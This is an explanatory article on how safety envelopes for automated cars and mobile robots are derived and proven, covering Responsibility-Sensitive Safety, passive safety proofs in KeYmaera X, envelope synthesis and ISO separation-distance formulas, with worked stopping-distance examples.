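# Safety envelopes for automated vehicles and mobile robots among people: how they are derived, proven and tested

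## What a safety envelope promises and what it assumes about people

A safety envelope is the set of actions that a vehicle may take in each situation while a stated safety claim still holds. Engineers derive the set from a model of how the vehicle and the people and objects around it move. A delivery robot's envelope in a hospital corridor might allow it to speed up when the nearest person is six metres away, but only to brake once the person is two metres away. Within the envelope, the robot's planning software can optimise for speed, comfort or battery life.

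The two main families of envelopes come from different fields. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to prove stopping rules for wheeled robots that share a floor with moving obstacles (*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, 2017). At Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua defined Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that give automated cars safe distances and required responses (*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, 2017).

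Mobileye turned to proof because it thought that road testing could never settle whether automated vehicles were safe enough. It put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving, and argued that the public would accept machines only at a thousandth of that rate. To show such a rate from its record, a fleet would have to drive about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software. The distance is so long largely because of the thousandfold target, which is Mobileye's own estimate. By the same reckoning, a fleet could show parity with human drivers after about thirty million miles. A proof avoids the mileage because it covers every case in the model at once, but, as Mitsch and colleagues point out, it cannot show that the model is realistic.

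### The boxed-in car

No proof could show that a car will never be in a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. They illustrate the problem with a drawing of a car surrounded by other cars on a busy road. The central car has no absolutely safe action, because it could not escape if a neighbour swerved into it. Ordinary traffic on a wide road produces such positions sooner or later, so a car required to avoid them would have to stay parked.

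So the promise has to be narrower, partly in which collisions it covers. RSS aims only to keep the car from being part of the cause of an accident. For robots, Mitsch and colleagues work mostly with passive safety, which means that the robot never collides while it is moving, though others may run into it once it has stopped.

Every envelope comes with reasonable behaviour bounds, which are assumed limits on other people's speed, acceleration, braking and delay, and the guarantee no longer holds when somebody goes outside them. For passive safety, Mitsch and colleagues assume only that a person moves continuously and no faster than some known speed, so the person may turn at any moment and head straight for the robot. Passive friendly safety, in which the robot also leaves others enough room to stop before they hit it, needs two more assumptions, a minimum braking strength and a longest reaction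 time for the person. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to RSS for logicians, gives an example from traffic. The proof allows for the car in front making an emergency stop at any moment, but not for a comet hitting that car and bringing it to an instant halt.

RSS assumes much more about people than the robot rules do. For example, it assumes that other drivers won't cut in recklessly, while the robot rules assume only a top speed. The example of the boxed-in car suggests why. All of its neighbours could be within the speed limit when one of them swerves. If the car assumed only a top speed for them, it would have to be able to stop before any of them could reach it, which it could not do at motorway speed with a car in the next lane. The weaker assumption is workable for a slow robot in a corridor.

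### Safety as a game

A guarantee against anything that people may do within their bounds has the form of a game between the vehicle and the people around it. In each control cycle (the interval between two decisions of the vehicle's software), the vehicle picks an action, and the people then pick any motion that the bounds permit. The vehicle loses if a collision that the guarantee covers ever happens. Ideally, the envelope contains exactly those actions after which the vehicle can still avoid losing, whatever the people do.

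The opponent represents all permitted behaviour, whether careless, distracted or hostile, and does not imply that pedestrians are trying to get run over. The game assigns no probabilities to these behaviours, so a step into the road that one person in a million would take counts as much as one that everybody would take, provided it is within the bounds.

Taken literally, this definition would have a vehicle search an endless future several times a second. Two ideas bring the question back to the present. The first is the fallback manoeuvre, an action, usually braking, that keeps the vehicle safe when no other action is allowed. The second is the invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every control cycle preserves. A train makes a good first example because it has only one dimension to move in. The example comes from Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, who adapted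 it from a case study of the European Train Control System. A train at position $p$ with speed $v$ must not pass a point $e$. It can accelerate at rate $A$ or brake at rate $B$, and it gets a chance to decide at least every $T$ seconds. Braking is the fallback, and from speed $v$ it takes a distance of $v^2/2B$. The invariant is therefore

$$e - p > \frac{v^2}{2B}.$$

While the train brakes, the distance left and the distance needed shrink at the same rate, so the margin between them stays constant and the invariant survives. Acceleration is another matter. Over a full cycle the train covers $vT + AT^2/2$ and ends up at speed $v + AT$, from which it still has to be able to stop. It may accelerate only if

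$$e - p > vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}.$$

For a train moving at 10 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s², acceleration at 2 m/s² and half a second between decisions, the first condition gives 10 metres and the second 17.35. With more than 17.35 metres to go, the envelope allows both accelerating and braking. From 17.35 metres down to 10, it allows only braking. At 10 metres or less the train cannot stop in time, but it never gets that close if it starts from a safe state and its controller stays within the envelope.

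A shield enforces the envelope on the vehicle. It checks each action the controller proposes and replaces or blocks any that falls outside the envelope. If the train's controller proposes to accelerate with 14 metres to go, the shield brakes instead. Nobody then has to prove anything about the controller, which may be machine-learned or too complicated for proof. Mitsch and colleagues describe the envelope as a "safety net" underneath any control algorithm. The envelope is only as reliable as its model. If the real brakes deliver 4 m/s², the train needs 12.5 metres to stop, but the invariant reserves only 10.

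### Every run and some run

The robot proofs use a notation called differential dynamic logic, which describes programs that mix decisions with continuous motion. Suppose a person stands $x$ metres from a parked robot in a corridor. This program, call it $\alpha$, describes what the person may do in the next $T$ seconds:

$$w := *;\ ?(-V \le w \le V);\ t := 0;\ \{x' = w,\ t' = 1\ \&\ t \le T\}$$

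The first piece, $w := *$, gives the velocity $w$ any value, which is how the logic models an unpredictable person. The test after the question mark discards every value beyond the top speed $V$. The part in braces then lets the distance change at rate $w$ for any length of time up to $T$.

Square brackets around a program mean "after every run", and angle brackets mean "after some run":

$$x > VT \rightarrow [\alpha]\, x > 0 \qquad\qquad 0 < x \le VT \rightarrow \langle\alpha\rangle\, x \le 0$$

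The first formula, the box formula, means that a person who starts more than $VT$ away cannot reach the robot in time, whatever velocity he picks. The second, the diamond formula, means that a person who starts closer can reach it in time with at least one choice of velocity. If the top speed is 2 m/s and the time is half a second, $VT$ is one metre. Safety claims are box formulas, but Mitsch and colleagues also need the diamond formula for passive friendly safety, where they prove that a person who starts far enough from the stopped robot has some way of halting without hitting it.

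An asterisk after a program, as in $\alpha^*$, means that the program repeats any number of times, with fresh choices in every round. The proof uses the invariant to handle this repetition. It shows that the invariant holds at the start, that one round of the program preserves it, and that it implies the safety claim. For the train, the two calculations above, one for braking and one for acceleration, show that a round preserves the invariant.

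Free choice also describes the vehicle's own controller. In the robot model, the controller may brake, stay put if it has already stopped, or drive on along some curve if a safety test succeeds. A box formula about this model covers all of these choices, so every action that passes its test is safe. But a box formula is also true of a program with no complete runs, so a controller whose tests never succeed would count as safe. Mitsch and colleagues put no test on braking, so their robot always has an action available. Kabra and colleagues make this requirement explicit in *CESAR*, where the envelope must contain at least one action at every point of the invariant.

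Differential game logic adds a second player. In the plain logic, a formula concerns either every combination of free choices or some combination, so all the choices fall on the same side. The game version divides them between two players, Angel and Demon, and its formulas state which of them has a winning strategy. In an example from Kabra and colleagues, Demon sets a point's velocity to 1 or −1, then Angel lets the point move along a line at that velocity for as long as she likes. Demon wins if the point does not end at zero. From any start other than zero, Demon can win by sending the point away from zero. If the point starts at zero, Angel can win by stopping at once. When the same program is written as a box formula in the plain logic, with both choices on one side, the formula is false from every start because some run always ends at zero. The plain logic cannot express a vehicle making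 a good choice in response to a person's bad one.

### Proven fallbacks and solved games

Neither main family of envelopes came from solving such a game. Mitsch and colleagues chose braking as the fallback, worked out by hand the conditions under which driving on would leave enough room to brake, and proved the result. RSS requires a car behind another to brake at a set rate after a bounded response time. The proof, as Hasuo retells it, assumes the worst that the bounds permit, with the car in front braking as hard as it can from the first moment while the car behind accelerates for its whole response time. He describes the rule as a condition that a car can check now and a response that keeps it safe from then on, which are equivalent to an invariant and a fallback.

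Fixing the fallback in advance makes the proof manageable, but the envelope then excludes any situation in which braking would fail and another manoeuvre would work. The train loses nothing, because accelerating cannot save it when braking cannot. Kabra and colleagues give an example where the loss is large. A robot in an L-shaped corridor can move only left or down, always at the same speed, and cannot stop. If it must pick one direction and keep it forever, only the vertical arm is safe. If it may switch direction once, most of the horizontal arm is safe too, provided that the corridor is wider than the distance the robot covers in one control cycle. Similarly, a braking-only envelope excludes situations in which a car is too close to an obstacle to stop but could still steer around it.

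*CESAR* is an algorithm that finds the conditions. The engineer supplies the possible actions, the equations of motion and the safety claim, and leaves the conditions blank. The algorithm writes the largest possible invariant as a game between controller and environment, then simplifies the game in ways that can only make it harder for the controller, until ordinary algebra can solve it. The first simplification is to allow one fallback action forever, and later ones allow a limited number of switches. The algorithm solved all eight of its test problems in under a minute each, and for six of them the envelope was shown by hand to be the largest possible. In the train problem, nobody else is on the track, and the environment controls only how soon the next decision comes.

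*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) computes envelopes for games in which two opposing sides both make choices throughout. In one example, a car follows another on a highway. In each cycle the lead car picks any acceleration between fixed limits, the follower then picks its own between the same limits, and both hold their choices for at most $T$ seconds. *CESAR* cannot express this problem, and the new method solved it in 91 seconds.

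In this game, the follower can stay safe whenever it is behind the lead car and no faster, whatever the distance between them. A car 200 metres back and 1 m/s faster is already outside the envelope. This is because cars in the model don't stop at zero speed but go into reverse if they keep braking. The follower can brake no harder than the lead car, so if the lead car keeps braking at its limit, the follower can never lose its extra speed. The follower also chooses its acceleration after the lead car does, which removes the response time that accounts for so much of the distance in RSS. The solution fits the game as written, but the game is a poor model of a road.

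The algebra step also takes a great deal of computation as formulas grow. In a separate test with a drone among randomly placed obstacles, the method of Kabra and colleagues found envelopes for 17 of 25 layouts and ran out of time on the other eight. An older tool that works with concrete numbers instead of symbols solved all 25, but each answer holds only for the speeds and positions entered. The hand-derived envelopes use symbols, so one proof covers every top speed, braking strength and delay that an engineer might enter.

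## Stopping distances proven for ground robots

The stopping rules that Mitsch and colleagues proved use five quantities. Four describe the robot: its current speed $s$, its greatest acceleration $A$, the braking $b$ that it can count on, and the longest time $\varepsilon$ between two of its decisions, including sensor and motor delays. The fifth, $V$, is the top speed of the people around it. The example robot in this section drives at 1 m/s, accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², and makes a decision at least every 0.1 seconds. The people around it move at up to 1.5 m/s.

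To be passively safe, this robot may accelerate only while everyone is more than 2.51 metres away. Its own motion accounts for 0.71 metres of that, and the other 1.8 metres allow for people walking towards it.

In *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (2013), Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer proved the first versions of the rules, for passive and passive friendly safety. With Vogelbacher, they later added rules for stationary obstacles and for robots with a limited field of view, and proved that a robot can still reach its destination. *Formally verifying navigation safety for ground robots* (2016) reports separate proofs of passive and passive friendly safety for another set of control algorithms.

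### The robot and the people in the model

The robot is modeled as a point that drives forward along circular arcs. Obstacles are enlarged by the robot's size to account for its body, and an arc with a very large radius serves as a straight line. Robots with steered front wheels can drive such arcs, as can robots that turn by spinning their two wheels at different speeds. The model doesn't allow sliding sideways or reversing, so it underestimates the ability of robots that can do either to avoid a collision.

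Four equations describe the motion:

$$p' = s\,d, \qquad s' = a, \qquad d' = \omega\, d^{\perp}, \qquad \omega' = \frac{a}{r}$$

A prime marks a rate of change. The robot has position $p$, acceleration $a$ and turning rate $\omega$, and it moves along an arc of radius $r$. It faces in direction $d$, a unit vector, and $d^{\perp}$ is $d$ turned by 90 degrees. The last equation keeps the robot on the same arc while its speed changes. The heading is a vector because an angle would bring in sines and cosines, and no algorithm can settle every question about such arithmetic.

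The robot may brake at $b$ at any time, but it may accelerate at $A$ along a new arc only if the nearest person is far enough away. Most of the work is determining the minimum safe distance.

The model limits only people's top speed, so a modeled person can run left at 1.5 m/s and, an instant later, run right at the same speed. No real person can do this, but the assumption covers every real way of walking, and the proof doesn't have to track anyone's momentum. In the basic model, people change velocity only when the robot makes a decision. Mitsch and colleagues then proved that the same margin is enough when people change velocity any number of times between decisions.

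The exaggeration means the robot needs more space, because it has to treat someone who is walking away as if they might turn back at full speed. Other models limit how sharply an obstacle can manoeuvre. In *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles* (2026), the safety condition compares that limit with the robot's ability to change speed or steer, whichever is weaker. If the limit is unknown, the method estimates an upper bound from recent observations, and the guarantee then holds only with the probability that the estimate is right.

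### Margins for walls and for people

Stationary obstacles are the simplest case. Mitsch and colleagues call a robot statically safe if it never hits one. If the example robot decides to accelerate, 0.1 seconds may pass before it can change course. In that time it covers $\varepsilon s + A\varepsilon^2/2$, or 0.105 metres, and reaches 1.1 m/s. It then needs $(s+A\varepsilon)^2/2b$, or 0.605 metres, to stop. The sum is the static margin of 0.71 metres, which Mitsch and colleagues write as

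$$\frac{s^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon s\right).$$

This is the train's condition for accelerating, rearranged so that the first term is the braking distance from the current speed and the second is the distance added by a late reaction. For the example robot, these distances are 0.5 and 0.21 metres.

Mitsch and colleagues modelled their controller on the dynamic window algorithm, an obstacle avoidance method that Fox, Burgard and Thrun published in 1997. That algorithm checks only the braking distance, so it would let the example robot drive at 1 m/s with a wall half a metre ahead. If the robot held that speed for 0.1 seconds before braking, it would hit the wall at about 0.45 m/s.

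Now suppose that the obstacle is a person, who can walk towards the robot for as long as it takes to stop. For the example robot this is the 0.1 seconds before it reacts plus 1.1 seconds of braking. In 1.2 seconds a person moving at 1.5 m/s covers 1.8 metres. The general expression is

$$V\left(\varepsilon + \frac{s+A\varepsilon}{b}\right) = \frac{Vs}{b} + \varepsilon V\left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right),$$

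and adding it to the static margin gives the passive margin:

$$\frac{s^2}{2b} + \frac{Vs}{b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon(s+V)\right).$$

For the example robot this comes to 2.51 metres.

When the robot is standing still ($s=0$), the passive margin is still 0.31 metres, so the example robot may set off towards somebody only a third of a metre away. If the person steps forward, the robot has to brake after half a centimetre. It satisfies the definition of passive safety throughout, but few people would be comfortable standing in front of it.

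Mitsch and colleagues also use the formulas to calculate how fast a robot may drive when the nearest obstacle is at a given distance. They take 1.25 metres for a corridor and 0.25 metres for a doorway. A robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 seconds may drive through the corridor at 1.48 m/s if the obstacle cannot move, but only at 0.77 m/s if it can move at 1 m/s. In the doorway, the limits are 0.61 m/s for an obstacle that cannot move and a little over 0.12 m/s for one that can. Another robot accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², decides every 0.1 seconds and drives among obstacles that move at 2 m/s. It cannot enter the doorway because its passive margin is 0.42 metres even at standstill, more than the 0.25 metres available.

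Better brakes help a great deal. If the 0.77 m/s robot could brake at 2 m/s², the formula would allow it 1.30 m/s in the corridor. (Anyone who looks up these examples should recompute them. A table of passive distances in the paper's appendix repeats the static figures, so it gives 0.61 metres for a case in which the passive formula gives 1.70.)

The doorway result looks absurd because the controller assumes that the door frame can move as fast as a person. Mitsch and colleagues point out that assuming the same top speed for every obstacle is inefficient. They therefore proved a version in which each obstacle has its own top speed and the robot checks a separate margin for each. With a top speed of zero for the frame and 1.5 m/s for people, the example robot could pass 0.25 metres from the frame at 0.52 m/s, provided that everybody is at least 1.33 metres away. The theorem assumes that the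 robot's sensors can tell a person from a door frame.

### Why the robot can always still brake

The proof has to show that a robot that obeys the passive margin never gets into a position from which it can't stop in time. The invariant is

$$s \neq 0 \;\rightarrow\; \|p-o\| > \frac{s^2}{2b} + \frac{Vs}{b},$$

where $o$ is the person's position. It means that a moving robot could brake to a halt before the person reached it. At 1 m/s this takes two metres. Passive safety follows at once, because a distance greater than a positive number is not zero. The invariant demands nothing of a robot that has stopped.

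Braking preserves the invariant. In time $t$ the robot covers $st - bt^2/2$ and the person covers at most $Vt$. The distance the invariant requires shrinks by exactly $st - bt^2/2 + Vt$, because the robot has slowed and will stop sooner.

The margin matters when the robot accelerates. Suppose the person is 2.51 metres away when the example robot starts to accelerate. After 0.1 seconds the robot has moved 0.105 metres and the person at most 0.15, which leaves at least 2.255 metres between them. The robot now drives at 1.1 m/s, for which the invariant requires $1.1^2/2 + 1.5 \times 1.1 = 2.255$ metres, so the margin is just large enough for the worst case. If the person had been only 2.4 metres away, the distance could have shrunk to 2.145 metres, and the person could have walked into the robot while it was still moving.

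The arithmetic so far assumes that the robot and the person approach each other in a straight line, but the theorem covers every arc the robot might drive and every path the person might take. Mitsch and colleagues prove these cases with differential invariants, which are statements that stay true throughout the motion. The robot's heading is a vector of length one, so neither of the robot's two coordinates can change faster than its speed. The robot therefore stays inside a square centred on its old position, with half-side equal to the distance it has driven. The person likewise stays inside a square with half-side $Vt$. No arc brings the robot closer to the person along either axis faster than a straight drive along that axis would.

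For the same reason, the proof measures distance along the two axes separately and uses the larger gap. If the gap along one axis is large enough, the straight-line calculation applies to that axis and the other one doesn't matter. As a result, the robot needs more distance from people who stand diagonally to the axes. Someone at 45 degrees has to be 2.51 metres away along both axes, which is 3.55 metres in a straight line.

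The prover, KeYmaera X, reduces each of these claims to a formula about real numbers that an algorithm can decide. For passive safety, Mitsch and colleagues wrote 12 lines of instructions, which the prover expanded into about 52,000 elementary steps. It ran them in less than five minutes, most of it spent on the final arithmetic. People still had to supply the central ideas. In their 2013 work, Mitsch and colleagues report that the prover of the time carried out 85% of the steps automatically, but they provided the invariants themselves.

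### Room for the other person to stop

A passively safe robot may stop just as a person reaches it. It may also stop just around a corner, leaving a running person no room to halt. The 2013 paper criticizes passive safety for letting a robot "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places".

Passive friendly safety rules this out by adding the distance a person needs to stop to the robot's margin. A person at top speed $V$ covers $\tau V$ within the longest reaction time $\tau$ and another $V^2/2b_o$ while braking at the minimum strength $b_o$. If people can brake at 3 m/s² and react within half a second, they need 0.75 metres to react and 0.375 metres to brake, or about 1.13 metres in all. The example robot's margin then grows from 2.51 to 3.64 metres.

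| Speed of the example robot | Static margin | Passive margin | Passive friendly margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s (setting off) | 0.01 m | 0.31 m | 1.44 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.24 m | 1.29 m | 2.41 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.71 m | 2.51 m | 3.64 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.44 m | 3.99 m | 5.11 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.41 m | 5.71 m | 6.84 m |

The extra distance depends only on the person, so it is the same at every robot speed and increases the margin proportionally more for slower robots. It nearly doubles the margin at 0.5 m/s and adds a fifth at 2 m/s.

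Passive friendly safety needs two proofs. The first, which resembles the proof of passive safety, shows that the robot keeps the larger distance for as long as it moves. The second has to show that this distance is enough for the person to avoid a collision. The basic model is unsuitable for the second proof because people in it can stop instantly from any speed, and so could avoid a collision from any distance. Mitsch and colleagues therefore wrote a second model, in which a person moves in a straight line, chooses an acceleration at least once every $\tau$ seconds and never exceeds speed $V$.

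The diamond formula about this person holds whenever the person starts more than $V^2/2b_o + \tau V$ from the stopped robot. Its proof uses a countdown instead of an invariant. It shows that a person at speed $v$ can stop within $n$ rounds of braking if $v - n\tau b_o \le 0$, and that each round reduces $n$ by one. With the numbers above, one half-second round is enough.

In the 2013 version, the person could also choose a new direction. The later paper fixes the direction, so that a robot can't rely on others to swerve around it. Mitsch and colleagues give the example of an intersection, where a stopped vehicle should not force other cars to change lanes.

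A diamond formula shows only that the person is able to stop. Someone looking at a phone may still walk into the robot, and under the definition that collision is the person's fault. The theorem also requires the extra distance at the start, even if the robot is standing still, so if somebody switches on a robot half a metre from a person, the theorem does not apply until the person moves away.

### People whom the sensors miss

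The rules so far assume that the robot can locate the nearest person in every direction. Even when it can, a passively safe robot has to stop if someone is close behind it, although driving on would take it away from them. Mitsch and colleagues think stopping may be right among pedestrians but unhelpful on a road with lanes.

Their alternative is passive orientation safety, which limits the robot's responsibility to what it can see. The field of view is a sector of angle $\gamma$, half of it on each side of the robot's heading. The robot keeps the usual passive margin from everybody whom it could see when it chose its current arc. It must also be able to stop before the arc takes it out of the sector that it saw at that moment, because someone might be standing just outside. An arc leaves the sector when the robot has turned through the angle $\gamma$, after a distance of $\gamma|r|$, so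 the second condition is

$$\gamma|r| > \frac{s^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon s\right).$$

The right-hand side is the static margin. If the example robot has a camera with a 90-degree (1.57-radian) view, its turning radius at 1 m/s must be at least 0.45 metres.

Under the weaker guarantee, a moving robot is no longer responsible for a collision if it could not see the person when it chose its arc and has not left the sector it saw. The person who came from outside its field of view is responsible instead. Mitsch and colleagues point out that this is enough to prevent collisions if all parties watch the 180 degrees in front of them and accept responsibility for what is there. It is also enough if lane markings keep the vehicles apart. Neither condition holds for a toddler in a shop, so the weaker guarantee suits a road better than a building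 full of people.

The second condition also has a gap, because it limits the width of the field of view but not its range. On a nearly straight path, the radius is so large that the condition holds at any speed. A robot whose sensors reach one metre could satisfy both conditions at 5 m/s, since a person two metres ahead would count as unseen. An engineer using these formulas would have to add a rule that the robot must be able to stop within the range of its sensors.

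### What errors cost

The first models assume that the robot's measurements of its position and speed are exact and that its motors and brakes carry out the controller's commands in full. Mitsch and colleagues relax each assumption in turn, each time proving passive safety with a larger margin.

Position errors add the least to the margin. If the robot's estimate of its own position is accurate to within $\Delta_p$, the margin grows by $\Delta_p$, so an error of 10 centimetres raises the example robot's margin from 2.51 to 2.61 metres. Errors in the person's position need no new theorem, because the robot can treat the person as larger by the same amount.

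An error in speed adds more to the required distance. The robot has to assume it is driving at its measured speed plus the largest possible error, and this higher speed appears in nearly every term of the formula. If the example robot measures 1 m/s but might be driving at 1.1 m/s, it needs 2.79 metres. Most of the increase comes from the person having longer to approach while the faster robot brakes.

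Weak brakes increase the stopping distance the most of the three. In the model, the robot achieves only some fraction of the acceleration or braking its controller requests, and this fraction can change from one cycle to the next. The worst case is full acceleration on a good floor followed by poor braking on a slippery one. If the brakes might deliver as little as 80% of their nominal strength, the example robot needs 3.07 metres to stop. If they might deliver only half, it needs almost 4.8 metres.

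Each of these theorems covers one kind of error. A real robot has all three kinds, so it would need a further proof, which Mitsch and colleagues did not give. They did turn their proofs into checks that run while the robot drives and react when its motion departs from the model.

The error bounds and $V$ are hard limits. An engineer can instead take them from a statistical distribution, and Mitsch and colleagues give the example of setting $V$ two standard deviations above and below the average. The guarantee then holds only with some probability. If walking speeds followed a normal distribution, about one person in 44 would walk faster than that limit, and a robot in a busy corridor would meet several such people every day.

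### What a closer check saves

The basic rule is more cautious than it needs to be. The basic robot can only accelerate fully or brake fully. If somebody is 2.4 metres away, the example robot can't accelerate, so it has to brake as hard as it can, even though coasting would be just as safe.

Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved a version in which the robot may pick any acceleration $a$ between $-b$ and $A$ and checks the margin for that particular choice:

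$$\frac{s^2}{2b} + \frac{Vs}{b} + \left(\frac{a}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{a\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon(s+V)\right).$$

For the example robot, the margin is 2.51 metres at full acceleration, 2.25 metres when it coasts, and two metres at full braking, which is the distance the invariant requires. With a person 2.4 metres away, the robot may now accelerate at up to about 0.58 m/s². A second formula covers a robot that would come to rest before the cycle ends. Without it, the calculation would have the robot reversing after it stopped, and would underestimate how far forward it had driven.

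Another refinement concerns the square around the robot in the proof. Mitsch and colleagues give the extreme example of a robot that drives at 4 m/s and decides once a second. On a circle with a circumference of two metres, it would go round twice between decisions and never be more than 0.64 metres from where it started, yet the basic rule requires four metres for the distance driven.

The refined rule uses the distance between the person and the circle on which the robot is driving. The arc is safe if the person can't reach that circle before the robot has stopped. For the example robot, this requires a distance of 1.8 metres from the circle. If the robot is driving almost straight ahead and somebody is standing two metres to its side, the basic rule would make it brake, but the refined rule lets it drive on. The robot may use whichever rule it can satisfy, and the proof covers both. The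 refined rule requires sensors that cover all directions, so it can't be combined with passive orientation safety.

### Proofs that the robot can still arrive

A robot that never moves satisfies every safety claim in this section. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved liveness, the property that something good eventually happens, in this case that the robot reaches its destination. Liveness cannot hold in the basic model, where people could step in front of the robot each time it found a new path, so a liveness proof has to limit how much people may obstruct the robot.

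The simplest proof leaves people out. The robot has to drive along a straight line to a waypoint and stop within a distance $\Delta_g$ of it. It must approach slowly enough to stop inside that region, which is $2\Delta_g$ long, even if it notices its arrival one cycle late. Its approach speed $V_g$ therefore has to satisfy

$$V_g\,\varepsilon + \frac{V_g^2}{2b} < 2\Delta_g.$$

If the example robot has to stop within 25 centimetres of the waypoint, it may approach at up to about 0.9 m/s. The theorem is that at least one run of the controller takes the robot into the region and no run takes it past the far end. The proof of the first part is again a countdown, this time of the control cycles the robot still needs to reach the region at its present speed.

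The theorem proves only that at least one run reaches the waypoint, which shows that the safety rules don't make it unreachable. The controller in this model may still brake for no reason and never arrive. To prove that the robot always arrives, Mitsch and colleagues had to forbid unnecessary braking. Every run of the stricter controller reaches the waypoint within a deadline. The deadline must allow time to speed up, drive to the region at the approach speed and stop, plus one cycle for a late reaction. From a standing start 10 metres from the region, the example robot needs a deadline of about 13 seconds if its approach speed is 0.9 m/s.

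The other progress proof covers one moving obstacle whose straight path crosses the robot's. It assumes the obstacle never drops below a minimum speed $V_{min}$, since it could otherwise stop at the crossing and block it permanently. The robot may speed up and cross first if it would reach the crossing before the obstacle even with the obstacle accelerating the whole way. It may also drive on if the obstacle, even at $V_{min}$, would already have passed by the time the robot arrives. Otherwise the robot follows the passive safety rule and waits.

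The proof splits the journey into waiting and crossing. While the robot waits, the obstacle advances by at least $\varepsilon V_{min}$ in every cycle, so it must clear the crossing after a finite number of cycles. The robot then accelerates and drives across. A version with a deadline also bounds the time this takes. A person six metres from the crossing who walks at 0.5 m/s or more is past it within 12 seconds, and the example robot, two metres short of the crossing, then needs at most 2.1 seconds more.

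A pedestrian who pauses on the crossing point to read a message breaks the theorem's assumption about minimum speed. The theorem also doesn't cover a steady stream of pedestrians, because it includes only one other party. Even so, its proof took far more work than the safety proofs, with 234 lines of instructions to the prover against 12 for passive safety.

Such proofs also need maintenance. Bohrer and colleagues had proved a related model in which a robot follows waypoints along arcs with no people or other vehicles around, but their proof scripts used commands that recent versions of KeYmaera X no longer offer. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) therefore proved the model again from scratch. The safety claim is that the vehicle stays close to the arc leading to its target and, if it reaches the target, is within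 a set range of speeds there. The progress claim, which combines a box and a diamond modality, is that after every run, if the vehicle is moving and the target lies ahead, some choice of accelerations takes it there.

Ishii then compared the model with Autoware, an open-source driving system, on 163 simulated routes through the Shinjuku district of Tokyo. He divided the recordings into stretches that each led to one target point, and checked whether the vehicle met the model's conditions and whether it reached the target. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the vehicle met the conditions and reached the target in 84% of the stretches in a simple simulator and 77% in a more detailed one. Whenever it met all the conditions, it reached the target. In most of the remaining stretches, the vehicle either began outside the model's starting conditions or broke a condition on the way and missed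 the target.

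## How fast people move around robots, and what happens when a robot stops

Passive safety assumes that nobody around the robot moves faster than a known top speed, $V$. It also assumes that a robot does little harm once it has stopped, since the definition excludes all collisions after that point. Factory engineers make the same two assumptions, and their formula for keeping robots away from people closely resembles the passive margin.

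### The separation formula in factories

A robot arm that shares its workspace with people may use speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the arm slows down or stops before that distance falls below a protective minimum. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out the method in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares successive editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The 2011 edition listed the method without detail. The 2025 edition incorporates much of the specification and requires whoever installs the robot to tell its users the stopping distances.

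*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from the specification:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates the separation needed between a person and a robot arm that moves at up to 5 m/s, reacts within 4 milliseconds and stops in another 100 milliseconds. It assumes the person moves at 1.6 m/s, the value that applies when no sensor measures their speed.

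| Term | Meaning | Value for the arm | Counterpart in the passive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 0.166 m | the terms with $V$ |
| $S_r$ | distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 0.020 m | $\varepsilon s$ |
| $S_s$ | distance the robot covers while braking | 0.050 m | $s^2/2b$ |
| $C$ | how far a hand or body can get past the sensor before it responds | left out | none |
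| $Z_d$ | error in the person's position | left out | a larger obstacle |
| $Z_r$ | error in the robot's position | 0.00005 m | $\Delta_p$ |

The total is 0.236 metres, but the braking distance looks too short. An arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s to rest in 0.1 seconds covers 0.25 metres. With that value the total would be 0.44 metres, before any allowance for the sensor.

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) writes the sum for a robot that brakes at a constant rate. In the symbols of the passive margin, it is

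$$\frac{s^2}{2b} + \frac{Vs}{b} + \varepsilon(s+V) + C.$$

Without $C$, this is the margin that Mitsch and colleagues proved for a robot that coasts until its next decision. It would be 26 centimetres too short for the example robot from the previous section if that robot might still be accelerating.

The second premise is easier to defend in a factory than on a pavement. ISO defines the separation distance as the distance that keeps people from reaching the danger before the dangerous movement has ended. For an arm bolted to the floor, stopping usually ends the danger, and the arm stops where everybody expects it to be. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes workcells where external observer systems also monitor the robot and the people. A delivery robot has to carry its own sensors and cannot see round a corner.

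Older safeguards don't allow for a machine that moves about. A light curtain, which stops a machine when somebody breaks its beams, must be far enough away for the machine to stop before the person reaches it. The trade publication Motion and Mechatronics gives the current formula as $S = KT + D_{DS} + Z$, where $K$ is the person's approach speed, $T$ is the time the whole system takes to stop, and the other two terms are allowances for reach and for error. If a machine takes half a second to stop, its curtain must be 0.8 metres away plus the allowances. The formula has no term for the machine's own movement towards the curtain.

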